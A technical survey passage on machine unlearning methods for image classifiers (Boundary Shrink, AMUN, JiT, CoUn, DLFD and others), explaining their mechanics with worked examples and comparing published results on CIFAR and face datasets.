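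$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-s}),$$

which falls as $s$ rises and never reaches a minimum. The push on $s$ is $1/(1+e^{s})$, which equals one minus the probability of "dog".

| Score gap $s$ | Prediction | Confidence | Push towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | Cat | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| −2 | Cat | 88% | 0.88 |
| 0 | Tie | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | Dog | 88% | 0.12 |
| 7 | Dog | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The network's confidence falls until the image reaches the boundary, then rises again on the other side, because the push at the boundary is still half its full strength. If training continues for long enough, the network labels the cat a dog with as much confidence as it once labeled it a cat. It has then learned the image a second time with a wrong label, and an attacker who looks for unusually high confidence could find it again.

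Low confidence therefore comes from the training schedule. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate 10,000 times smaller than in the original training and got the low confidence they wanted. The entropy of the outputs on the forgotten class was close to that of the retrained network, whereas random labels raised it much further. Their plot after Boundary Shrink shows the forgotten images only partly dispersed among the other classes, as one would expect from training that stopped early.

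A schedule that works on one dataset may not suit another, because ten epochs can mean very different amounts of training. A class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so ten epochs take about 790 updates in batches of 64, the size that Chen and colleagues used for the original training. A person in VGGFace2 has about 363 images on average, so ten epochs take only about 60 updates. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) cites a finding that Boundary Shrink typically converges within 40 to 60 updates on a ResNet, and tests the method with 100 and 500 updates. Rather than fix the number of epochs, a developer would do better to stop when the network's confidences on the forgotten class resemble those that a network gives to unseen images of a class it never trained on.

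Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues make a related objection to every method that trains on wrong labels. They argue that the images to be forgotten are ordinary examples of their class, so a network can't learn to get them wrong and still classify similar images correctly. Such methods need a small learning rate and early stopping to avoid ruining the model. In their experiment, fine-tuning on unaltered images with adversarial labels, as Boundary Shrink does, greatly reduced test accuracy.

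That experiment used a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 times the rate in the original Boundary Shrink experiments. The objection is strong for random-sample unlearning, where the retain set still contains thousands of cats that the network should classify correctly. It is much weaker when the whole class is removed, because the retrained network also misclassifies every cat. Even then, too much training can damage neighbouring classes, since a network trained to label cats as dogs may also change which other images it labels as dogs.

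### Later variants

*CovarNav* (2023) describes a method for developers who no longer have the retain set. The method first uses the trained network to construct 100 artificial images for each retained class. It then relabels each forgotten image as the wrong class that scores highest on the unaltered image, so there is no adversarial step. During fine-tuning, it allows only changes that should preserve the network's response to the retained classes.

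This last restriction works layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on a retained image whenever $\Delta W x = 0$. Suppose all retained images produce inputs of the form $(a, 0)$ and a forgotten image produces $(1, 1)$. Changing only the second column of $W$ then alters the layer's output for the forgotten image but not for the retained ones. In a real network, inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the method can ignore the directions in which retained inputs vary least, but it then protects the retained images only approximately.

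The experiments tried three labelling rules with and without this restriction. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-18 after removing one class of CIFAR-10:

| Label for forgotten images | Restriction | Forget | Retain | Test, remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.83 | 96.04 | 85.79 |
| Random | Yes | 0.01 | 96.12 | 85.29 |
| Boundary Shrink's | No | 0.29 | 96.91 | 86.92 |
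| Boundary Shrink's | Yes | 0.03 | 97.75 | 87.49 |
| Highest wrong score | No | 0.00 | 99.20 | 88.98 |
| Highest wrong score | Yes | 0.00 | 99.27 | 89.02 |
| Retrained network | – | 0.00 | 99.50 | 86.46 |

Most of the improvement over Boundary Shrink comes from the simpler label, probably because the highest-scoring wrong class needs the smallest rise in score to become the prediction. A large adversarial step may instead reach a class that the network scored low for the original image. The restriction matters more for faces, where adding it to the simpler label raised test accuracy on the remaining people from 77.93% to 80.96%.

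*CovarNav* treats higher accuracy on the remaining classes as better, but the comparison is less one-sided when the standard is closeness to a retrained network. On CIFAR-10's test images, plain Boundary Shrink is within half a point of the retrained network's accuracy, while the full CovarNav method is 2.6 points above it. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* also presents its method as shifting decision boundaries. According to *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), that method uses the retain set to adjust the boundary.

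Other researchers have kept the adversarial step and tried to improve it. Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, argue that a single step often stalls. They take many shrinking steps with random noise, and can add a penalty on the length of the alteration $\delta$, so that the search maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y, w_0) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

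Without the noise and the penalty, the update is the same as Boundary Shrink's. The noisy search provably reaches a point where the loss has almost no slope. This doesn't guarantee that it finds the nearest boundary, because the slope is already almost zero at an image that the network classifies with near certainty.

In a test that removed one class of CIFAR-10 from an All-CNN, the penalty brought no benefit. Without it, accuracy was 8.9% on the forgotten class and 84% on the others. With the penalty at two different strengths, accuracy on the forgotten class was 12% and 9.4%, and accuracy on the others was 81% both times. The form of the label had a much larger effect. When Nahass and colleagues trained on the network's full set of scores instead of a single hard label, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 18%.

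They also applied both methods to a forget set that was not a class. Their network diagnosed eye diseases from photographs of the retina, and they removed the training images that came from one model of camera. The table gives results on unseen photographs, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, removed camera | Accuracy, other photographs | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 55 | 71 | 62 |
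| Boundary Shrink | 9 | 49 | 74 |
| Nahass and colleagues' variant | 10 | 51 | 58 |

Nahass and colleagues count the low accuracy for the removed camera as a success, because they want a network that no longer uses such images. Judged against retraining, it is over-unlearning, which means changing predictions that the retrained network would have kept. The retrained network could still diagnose more than half of these photographs because it had learned about the same diseases from other photographs. After either boundary method, the network misdiagnosed nearly all of them, and its accuracy on the other photographs fell by at least 20 points.

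## Moving the boundary around single examples

Boundary Shrink trains the network to put every forgotten image in a wrong class. In random-sample unlearning, this usually goes too far, because the retrained model still classifies most forgotten images correctly, only with less confidence. The boundary should usually move closer to a forgotten image without passing it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed AMUN (Adversarial Machine UNlearning) to do this.

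### How AMUN works

For each forgotten image $x$ with label $y$, AMUN looks for the closest altered copy $x'$ that the network misclassifies. It starts searching within a small radius of $x$ and doubles the radius until the predicted label changes. At each radius, it runs a strong search called PGD-50, which takes 50 steps, each a tenth of the radius long, in directions that raise the loss. AMUN then stores the copy with the wrong label $y'$ that the network gave it.

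Finally, it fine-tunes the network on both versions of each image, and on the retain set $D_r$ if the developer still has it:

$$\min_w \sum_{x \in D_f} \left[\mathcal{L}(x, y, w) + \mathcal{L}(x', y', w)\right] + \sum_{x \in D_r} \mathcal{L}(x, y, w)$$

AMUN keeps training the network on the images it should forget, with their correct labels, which is odd for an unlearning method. When the forget set was very large, the researchers got somewhat better results by leaving out the unaltered images.

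Suppose the search fails at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 and succeeds at 0.4. If the search is reliable, the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.4 from the image. The copy may be 0.4 away, which is almost twice as far as necessary if the boundary is just over 0.2 away. One more search at 0.3 would halve the range where the boundary could be. If the search missed an adversarial example at 0.16, the copy could be 2.5 times as far as necessary.

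### Why the boundary moves towards the image

Consider the straight line from the image to its copy, and let $s$ be the score of the true class minus the score of the rival class. Suppose $s$ is 6 at the image and falls by 20 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.3 away and a copy at 0.4 has $s = -2$. Fine-tuning pushes $s$ up at the image with strength $1/(1+e^6) = 0.002$ and down at the copy with strength $1/(1+e^2) = 0.12$. The push at the copy is almost 50 times as strong, because the network is less certain there. If the slope stays the same, $s$ falls at both points until the two pushes are equal:

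| | $s$ at the image | $s$ at the copy | Distance to the boundary | Confidence in the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | −2 | 0.3 | 99.8% |
| After | 4 | −4 | 0.2 | 98.2% |

The boundary ends up halfway between the image and the copy. The network still classifies the image correctly but is less confident. Boundary Shrink doesn't hold the boundary at such a point, because nothing in its training objective penalizes the image for crossing it.

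The example also shows why the copy must be close. If the copy were 0.8 away on the same line, the halfway point would be at 0.4, so the boundary would move away from the image and the network's confidence would rise to 99.97%. AMUN brings the boundary closer only if the copy is less than twice as far from the image as the boundary is. Doubling the search radius keeps the copy within that limit if the search is reliable and starts from a small enough radius.

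A real network could also steepen its slope. With a slope of 40 and the boundary at 0.2, $s$ would be 8 at the image and −8 at the copy, so the network would fit both labels with more confidence than before. AMUN should therefore work better on smooth networks. Using a theorem that assumes a convex loss, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny concludes that AMUN's performance depends on the network's smoothness and on whether adversarial examples for the original network also fool the retrained one.

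Changing a network's parameters to suit one image can affect its predictions for others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give two reasons to expect little damage. First, the copy is much closer to its original than other training images are, so the boundary should move only locally. Second, the network already gives the copy this wrong label before fine-tuning, so training on that label doesn't contradict what the network has learned.

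Their confidence plots support the main prediction. After AMUN, the curve for forgotten images moved away from the curve for retained images and towards the one for test images. But each copy moves the boundary in only one direction from its image, and *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearned networks can still correctly classify slightly altered forgotten images that a retrained network misclassifies.

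### Replacing the adversarial examples

To find out whether the adversarial examples matter, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced them with four other sets:

| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered image | The adversarial copy's wrong label |
| Unaltered image | A different wrong label |
| Adversarial copy | A different wrong label |
| Random point at the same distance as the copy | The adversarial copy's wrong label |

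They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each set for 20 epochs, using copies of a random tenth of CIFAR-10. They added the whole training set in one condition, only the forget set in another, and nothing in a third.

Training on the real adversarial examples plus the whole training set left test accuracy about as high as ordinary further training did. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers added only the forget set to the adversarial examples. It fell further when they trained on the adversarial examples alone, but the network remained fairly accurate even though every label was wrong. All four substitutes lowered accuracy considerably more, especially without the retain set. The pattern was similar for half of CIFAR-10.

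The random points are the most informative substitute because they have the same labels as the adversarial copies and lie at the same distances from the original images. A random step in 3,072 dimensions rarely crosses a nearby boundary, so the network probably still classifies most of these points correctly, and their wrong labels contradict its predictions. A copy therefore needs to be close to the original image and have a label that the network already gives it. But the substitutes might do less damage at a lower learning rate.

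Two further tests kept the wrong labels but obtained the copies with less computation. In one, a weaker search calculated the gradient once and kept moving in that direction until the label changed. If this failed, the search added a small random change and started again. In the other, the copies came from a separately trained network of the same design. The table shows test accuracy and the membership AUC for distinguishing forgotten images from unseen ones, both in percent. The retrained networks' test accuracy is 94.33% with a tenth removed and 91.85% with half removed.

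| Retain set | Share removed | Test: PGD-50 | Test: weaker search | Test: other network | AUC: PGD-50 | AUC: weaker search | AUC: other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 10 | 93.45 | 93.87 | 92.64 | 50.18 | 50.64 | 48.70 |
| Available | 50 | 92.39 | 89.41 | 91.49 | 49.99 | 50.93 | 47.36 |
| Missing | 10 | 91.67 | 92.14 | 90.56 | 52.24 | 56.58 | 48.29 |
| Missing | 50 | 89.43 | 90.12 | 83.61 | 52.60 | 54.54 | 51.11 |

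The weaker search mostly harmed forgetting. Test accuracy was slightly higher than with PGD-50 in three of the four settings, but without the retain set the attack recognised forgotten images more easily. The weaker search found a more distant copy for over 96% of images, and the researchers think this distance let the network fit both the image and the copy without changing much. This fits the example with a copy 0.8 away.

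Copies from another network instead lowered test accuracy in every setting, by almost 6 points when half the data was removed without using the retain set. Some of these copies do not fool the unlearning network, so their wrong labels contradict its predictions, as the random points' labels probably do.

### Robust networks and repeated requests

Networks that resist adversarial examples could be difficult for AMUN, because their nearest adversarial examples tend to be farther away. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested it on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, removing a tenth of CIFAR-10. The results are in percent:

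| Network | Forget | Retain | Test | AUC, forgotten against unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 82.33 | 94.22 | 81.72 | 50.04 |
| AMUN with the retain set | 82.65 | 94.33 | 84.99 | 47.18 |
| AMUN without the retain set | 81.38 | 87.45 | 79.74 | 54.61 |

With the retain set, AMUN almost exactly matched the retrained network's accuracy on forgotten and retained images. But it classified forgotten images less accurately than test images, and the attack's AUC fell below 50%, meaning the attack tended to rate forgotten images as less likely than unseen ones to have been training data. The researchers report an average gap of 1.02, although the four differences in the table average 1.64. Without the retain set, accuracy on retained images fell by almost 7 points, the attack could still distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones slightly better than chance, and the average gap was 3.57.

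On the networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, AMUN brought the AUC to between 49.1% and 49.7% in every setting, though those networks are an easy test.

AMUN handles repeated deletion requests less well. When the researchers removed 10% of CIFAR-10 in five rounds, it became less effective with each round. With the retain set available, the earlier rounds still trained the network on images that later requests would delete, which made it more confident in them. Without the retain set, each round trained the network on only 1,000 images and their copies, and the network's general accuracy declined. Searching for new copies after every round helped slightly, because the boundary had moved since the previous search. The researchers suggest that a developer without the retain set should collect several requests and process them together.

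### Forcing an error

Nahass and colleagues also look for a nearby point on the other side of the boundary, but they use it to make the network misclassify the forgotten image. They describe unlearning as a two-level optimisation, in which the solution to an inner problem becomes part of an outer one. The inner problem looks for the smallest alteration that makes the original network assign little probability to the true class:

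$$\delta_i = \arg\min_\delta \ell(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{y_i}(x_i + \delta; w_0) \le \kappa$$

Here $\ell$ measures the size of the alteration and $\kappa$ is a threshold. The class that the original network predicts for $x_i + \delta_i$ becomes the new label, $y_i^b$. The outer problem then finds new parameters:

$$\min_w \sum_{i \in D_f} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i^b, w) + \phi \sum_{i \in D_r} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i, w)$$

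Setting $\phi$ to zero removes the need for retained images. The paper's general formula subtracts the sum over the forget set, which would train the network away from the new labels, but its algorithm minimises that sum, as shown here.

The inner problem here depends only on the original parameters $w_0$, so the method can find all the new labels once and then fine-tune as usual. Many other two-level problems require solving the inner problem again after every change to the outer solution.

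The researchers set $\kappa$ to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If the true class's probability is below $1/K$, some other class must have a higher one, so the prediction has changed. With two classes, this threshold lies exactly on the boundary. With ten, it is stricter than necessary, because the true class could tie with another at 45% each, which puts the image on the boundary while the true class is still far above the 10% threshold. The smallest alteration that meets the condition can therefore end well beyond the boundary, possibly in a class that isn't the nearest.

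Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, so requiring $p_y \le \kappa$ is the same as requiring a loss of at least $-\log \kappa$, or 2.3 for ten classes. The search therefore raises the loss with the noisy steps already described, which include Boundary Shrink's update as a special case, rather than solving the constrained problem directly. In the printed update rule, the penalty on the size of the alteration has the wrong sign and would push the altered image farther from the original. If the researchers' code has the same error, that may explain why the penalty brought no benefit in their CIFAR-10 test.

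Nahass and colleagues also have a different goal from AMUN's. They require the network to misclassify the forget set and stay accurate on everything else. They argue that forcing these errors stops outdated medical data from contributing to later predictions, but accept that matching a retrained model is the appropriate goal when someone requests deletion for privacy reasons.

Their experiment on half of one CIFAR-10 class shows how far apart the two goals are. The results are in percent:

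| Method | Accuracy, forgotten half | Accuracy, other images | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.4 | 94.9 | 52.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 15.8 | 85.2 | 78.6 |
| Nahass and colleagues' variant | 21.0 | 86.5 | 78.4 |

The retrained network learned about the class from the remaining half, so it recognised most of the forgotten images. Forcing the network to misclassify them lowered accuracy on the other images by more than 8 points and made the forgotten images easier to identify. The researchers suggest that moving the boundary this way may leave sharp decision regions around forgotten images, which an attacker can exploit.

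They also tried to remove photographs of eyes in which the eyelids were more than 12 millimetres apart, a common feature of thyroid eye disease. The retrained network diagnosed 100% of unseen photographs with this feature correctly, compared with 50% after Boundary Shrink and 38% after their variant. Every accuracy reported for this group is a multiple of one eighth, so the group probably contained only eight photographs, too few for the exact percentages to mean much. Such errors are still serious in medicine, and Nahass and colleagues warn that a network could misdiagnose patients because they had asked for their data to be removed. They propose registers of patients and groups whose data a model has unlearned, but these registers would have to record who asked to be forgotten.

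Training on retained images as well helps preserve accuracy on the remaining data, but it can undo much of the forgetting. When a whole CIFAR-10 class was removed, adding a small retain term that used the network's full scores raised accuracy on the other classes from 84% to 87%, but it also raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 8.9% to 49%.

### Smoothing the output around an image

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for developers who have only the network and the forget set. It argues that unlearning should change the network most for images from which it learned something it couldn't have inferred from the rest. For example, a network trained on a million pictures of black cats would learn almost the same thing without one ordinary picture, but an unusual picture near the decision boundary may have shaped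 the boundary there.

The developer can't measure directly how much an image taught the network, so the method uses the steepness of the network's output near the image as a substitute. Called Just in Time, or JiT, it adds random noise $\xi_j$ to each forgotten image $N$ times and reduces the average change in output per unit of noise:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x + \xi_j)\|}{\|\xi_j\|}$$

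Unlike AMUN and Boundary Shrink, JiT needs neither a wrong label nor a search for an adversarial example. In the experiments, it made one pass over the forget set and ran more than five times faster than Boundary Shrink.

Near the boundary, noise that points towards it changes the output more than noise that points away. Foster and colleagues conclude that reducing this change will pull the boundary towards the image and make the network less certain. In their low-dimensional tests it did. However, the loss only rewards a flat output, and an output can be flat for more than one reason. The table uses a two-class logistic model, with the image's score in the first column and two noisy copies on either side of it:

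| Case | Image's score | Copies' scores | Confidence | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image near the boundary | 2 | 1 and 3 | 88% | 0.111 |
| Image far from the boundary | 7 | 6 and 8 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Near image after halving the slope | 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 73% | 0.098 |
| Near image after moving the boundary away | 3 | 2 and 4 | 95% | 0.051 |

The top two rows support the idea behind JiT, since the loss for the distant image is about a hundred times smaller, so minimising it should change the network little. In the bottom two rows, halving the slope lowers the network's confidence, as intended, but moving the boundary away reduces the loss more and makes the network more confident. Larger noise that reaches across the boundary favours a gentler slope, so whether JiT forgets an image or reinforces it may depend on the amount of noise.

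Foster and colleagues judge success by how close the network comes to a retrained one, and some of their results come close. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the outputs for a forgotten class did not differ statistically significantly from that of the retrained network. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the match is much closer than the original network's. Accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 99% to 97%. On a set of celebrity faces, JiT reduced accuracy on one forgotten person to 1.9%, while Boundary Shrink left it at 79.4%.

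The results vary a lot between classes, partly because the researchers tuned the settings on one class and reused them for the others. A vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, still recognised 51.9% of rockets and 93.9% of lamps after JiT was used to remove those classes. With Boundary Shrink, the figures were 0% and 2%.

The hardest results for JiT's central idea come from removing part of a class. The researchers grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones and removed one original class from its group. These are the vision transformer's accuracies on the removed part, in percent:

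| Removed part | Original | Retrained | JiT | Boundary Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 96.4 | 93.2 | 0.0 | 93.3 |
| Sea | 99.2 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 78.9 |
| Rockets | 94.5 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Lamps | 89.6 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 89.6 |
| Mushrooms | 97.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 88.4 |

The retrained network could still put babies and the sea in the right groups because it had learned from similar images. According to the reasoning behind JiT, the method should have changed little there, yet it made the network misclassify every image. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that JiT made the network forget too much with these settings and suggest more cautious ones. A developer without the retain set may struggle to choose such settings, although unseen images could help.

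JiT also has trouble with batch normalisation, a common component of ResNets that makes an image's output during training depend on the other images in its batch. Smoothing the output around one image then also involves the others, so the researchers advise a different kind of normalisation.

### How the three methods differ

| Method | What it moves | Data it needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
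| AMUN | The boundary, to a point between the image and its altered copy | Forget set, and preferably the retain set | Behaving like a retrained network |
| Nahass and colleagues' variant | The boundary, past the image | Forget set, with the retain set optional | Misclassifying the forget set and staying accurate elsewhere |
| JiT | The slope of the output around the image | Forget set only | Behaving like a retrained network |

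These differences matter most for images that a retrained network would get wrong. AMUN lowers the network's confidence in them, but training on their true labels tends to keep them on the correct side of the boundary. This has little effect on CIFAR-10, the dataset in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments, because the retrained network misclassifies fewer than one in ten forgotten images. On TinyImageNet with VGG16, about four in ten forgotten images should end up misclassified, so AMUN could leave too many classified correctly. Forced misclassification gives the right result for those images but the wrong one for the other six in ten.

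## Pulling forgotten and retained examples together inside the network

An image's features are the numbers that represent it just before the network's last layer. AMUN and Boundary Shrink change these features only indirectly, by choosing labels for the network to learn, while other methods set a target for the features themselves. Training without trucks doesn't push a network to learn features that distinguish trucks, so it represents them with features it learned from other images. Methods that target features therefore try to move the forgotten images in among the retained ones, where a retrained network would put them.

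Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, arrived at this target by studying the reverse of unlearning, in which a model learns a new class. They trained a ResNet-18 on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the features of all ten. Images of the tenth class were scattered among the nine clusters, mostly near the classes they resembled. When the researchers added the tenth class to the training data, its images left those clusters and formed their own. Unlearning the class should therefore move its images back into the other nine clusters.

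### Dimensional alignment

To measure the move, Seo and colleagues first find the directions that matter most for the retained images. Let the columns of a matrix $F_r$ be the retained features. The eigenvectors of $F_r F_r^\top$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the features along its direction. The method keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which span the retained subspace. How many it keeps depends on the matrix's effective rank, a count of directions in which those with small eigenvalues contribute little.

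If $P$ is the projection onto this subspace and $F_f$ holds the forgotten features, the dimensional alignment is

$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\|F_f F_f^\top P\|}{\|F_f F_f^\top\|},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if all forgotten features lie in the retained subspace and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. For a single forgotten image with feature $f$, it reduces to $\|Pf\|/\|f\|$, the share of the feature's length that survives the projection.

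For example, suppose each image has two features, and two retained images have the features $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Then

$$F_r F_r^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The horizontal direction has 90% of the total, so we keep only that one. A forgotten image at $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and projects to $(3, 0)$, which gives an alignment of $3/5 = 0.6$. If unlearning moves it to $(4.8, 1.4)$, its length is still 5 but its alignment rises to 0.96.

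The training loss is $-\mathrm{DA}^2$, which falls from −0.36 to −0.92 in this example. Its gradient changes only the forgotten features, because the network could otherwise raise the alignment by distorting the retained ones. A second loss, on the outputs, takes the network's own probabilities, sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0, 0.67 and 0.33. Training alternates between an epoch with these two losses and an epoch of ordinary training on retained images. Training needs only as many retained images as forgotten ones.

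| Forget set | Original | Retrained | Seo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One class of CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| One class of TinyImageNet | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Part of a broader class | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Retraining raises the alignment in every row of the table, which is better evidence than the plots. The poisoned images had a patch that made the original network give the attacker's chosen label 99.5% of the time. This fell to 8.3% after unlearning, compared with 7.4% after retraining. The alignment loss keeps falling until the alignment reaches 1, but networks retrained without a whole class end up well below 1, so a developer who used the loss alone could raise the alignment further than retraining does.

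On CIFAR-10, training with the alignment loss but without the output loss raised the alignment to 0.76. Training with the output loss but without the alignment loss raised it to 0.67, almost three-quarters of the way from the original network's value to the retrained network's. Changing the outputs a network is trained to produce can therefore rearrange its features substantially.

Seo and colleagues leave out random-sample unlearning, arguing that randomly chosen images add no meaningful information to the images that remain. This may be true of what the network learns about cats in general, but membership attacks can still detect that a particular cat image was in the training data. Dimensional alignment would be little help in detecting this. Forgotten and retained cat images share the same main directions even before unlearning, so their alignment should start close to 1.

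The retained subspace also comes from the network being changed, and retraining might have produced different features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses a small model that can use either a simple shortcut or a more complex feature. The complex feature gives the right answer for every retained example and the wrong one for every forgotten example. The model doesn't learn this feature when trained on all the data, but retraining without the forgotten examples makes it emerge and the shortcut become negligible. Aligning forgotten examples with the original model's features can't by itself create a feature that the model never learned.

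### CoUn: contrastive learning on the retain set

The most direct way to bring forgotten and retained examples together is to choose where each forgotten image should go. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) describes a method called DUCK, which moves each forgotten image's features towards the nearest centre of a wrong class. After random-sample unlearning, most forgotten images should stay in their own class, so DUCK would misplace them.

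CoUn doesn't train on the forgotten images at all. It fine-tunes the original network on the retain set, adding a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss. For each retained image, it makes two versions by random cropping and flipping, with features $z_n$ and $z'_n$ scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss is

$$\ell(z_n) = -\log \frac{e^{z_n \cdot z'_n/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_n \cdot z'_j/\tau}},$$

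where the sum covers all images in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when the two versions of an image become more alike and when different images become less alike. It ignores labels, so it also pushes apart two images of the same class.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a picture of a truck has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second version, 0.8 to another truck and 0.4 to a ship. These three images contribute 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5% of the sum. The push away from another image is proportional to that image's share, so the loss pushes the first truck away from the other truck about 55 times as strongly as from the ship.

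Clusters therefore spread out and can run into their neighbours, which researchers call cluster collision. The classification loss pulls retained images back into their own clusters, but nothing does this for the forgotten images. Their features depend on the same parameters, so they shift along with the features of similar retained images. According to *CoUn*, the forgotten images end up in the retained clusters they most resemble.

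This explanation is plausible, and one experiment supports it. Stronger alterations to the images made the forgotten clusters tighter, and unlearning got worse. The paper's mathematical argument is weaker because it only derives a higher upper bound on the error rate for forgotten images than for retained ones, which doesn't imply that the error rate itself is higher.

The table shows how ResNet-18 networks classified forgotten trucks from CIFAR-10, in percent:

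| Forget set | Network | Truck | Automobile | Airplane | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trucks | Retrained | 0.00 | 69.32 | 13.47 | 12.60 |
| All trucks | Further training on the retain set | 0.00 | 70.29 | 12.38 | 13.12 |
| All trucks | CoUn | 0.00 | 69.60 | 13.96 | 13.13 |
| Random tenth of all images | Retrained | 97.42 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Random tenth of all images | Further training on the retain set | 98.12 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
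| Random tenth of all images | CoUn | 97.84 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

CoUn matches the retrained network very closely, but so does further training without the contrastive loss. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 contains about 500 trucks, so the two methods differ by only one or two images in the "truck" column. The case for the contrastive loss depends more on harder datasets and larger forget sets. The next table gives average gaps from the retrained network after random-sample unlearning, with the best of the paper's other main baselines for comparison:

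| Dataset and network | Share removed | Further training | Best other baseline | CoUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | 1.66 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% | 3.36 | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 50% | 6.89 | 2.11 | 1.30 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 10% | 2.76 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50% | 3.62 | 2.01 | 1.59 |
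| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 10% | 14.78 | 3.98 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50% | 21.05 | 4.86 | 3.91 |

When half of CIFAR-10 is forgotten, *CoUn* reports a gap of 0.90 for the NegGrad+ baseline, but calculates it from the network retrained without a tenth of the data. Using the network retrained without half the data gives 3.26, so the table shows the next-best baseline instead.

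CoUn has the smallest gap in every row, though its lead is often narrow when only a tenth of the data is removed. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 removed from a ResNet-18, CoUn classified 78.0% of forgotten images correctly, compared with 75.7% for the retrained network and 83.6% for further training. CoUn also loses accuracy on unseen images. Its test accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 72.9%, compared with 75.6% for the retrained network, and on the vision transformer it was more than 5 points below the retrained network's. The ResNet-18 run took about a third as much computation as retraining.

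### Moving retained features away

Distribution-Level Feature Distancing (DLFD) works in the opposite direction. Choi and Na developed it in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning* (2025) for networks that predict age, emotion or gender from photographs of faces. The forget set contains photographs of particular people, who belong to many classes. After unlearning, the network should still perform its task.

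Some features, such as hair length and facial structure, help a network both identify a person and judge gender. A method that raises the error on forgotten photographs can damage these shared features and weaken their links to the correct labels. Choi and Na call this correlation collapse. In their plots, age groups form separate clusters in the original network, but the clusters merge after such a method is applied.

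DLFD instead alters the retained photographs, in repeated steps of the form

$$x^* \leftarrow x^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^*}\left[D - \lambda \mathcal{L}\right]\right).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the features of the altered photographs and those of the forgotten photographs, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Each step moves the altered photographs away from the forgotten people and is meant to keep the photographs recognisable as members of their own class. The network then trains on the altered photographs with their correct labels. The weight $\lambda$ rises during training, and the method returns to unaltered photographs once a membership attack performs close enough to random guessing.

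The distance $D$ is an optimal transport distance, roughly the lowest average cost of matching one group of features to the other. Suppose one retained feature has matching costs of 1 and 4 with two forgotten features, and a second retained feature has costs of 3 and 2 with the same two. One pairing has an average cost of $(1 + 2)/2 = 1.5$ and the other has an average of $(4 + 3)/2 = 3.5$, so the distance is 1.5. DLFD uses a smoothed version that is faster to calculate.

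For a ResNet-18, the table gives test accuracy in percent and how many points the membership attack's accuracy was from the 50% expected by guessing:

| Task | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: retrained | Accuracy: DLFD | Attack: original | Attack: retrained | Attack: DLFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 63.3 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Emotion | 75.4 | 69.0 | 66.1 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
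| Three attributes | 92.1 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Gender | 90.2 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

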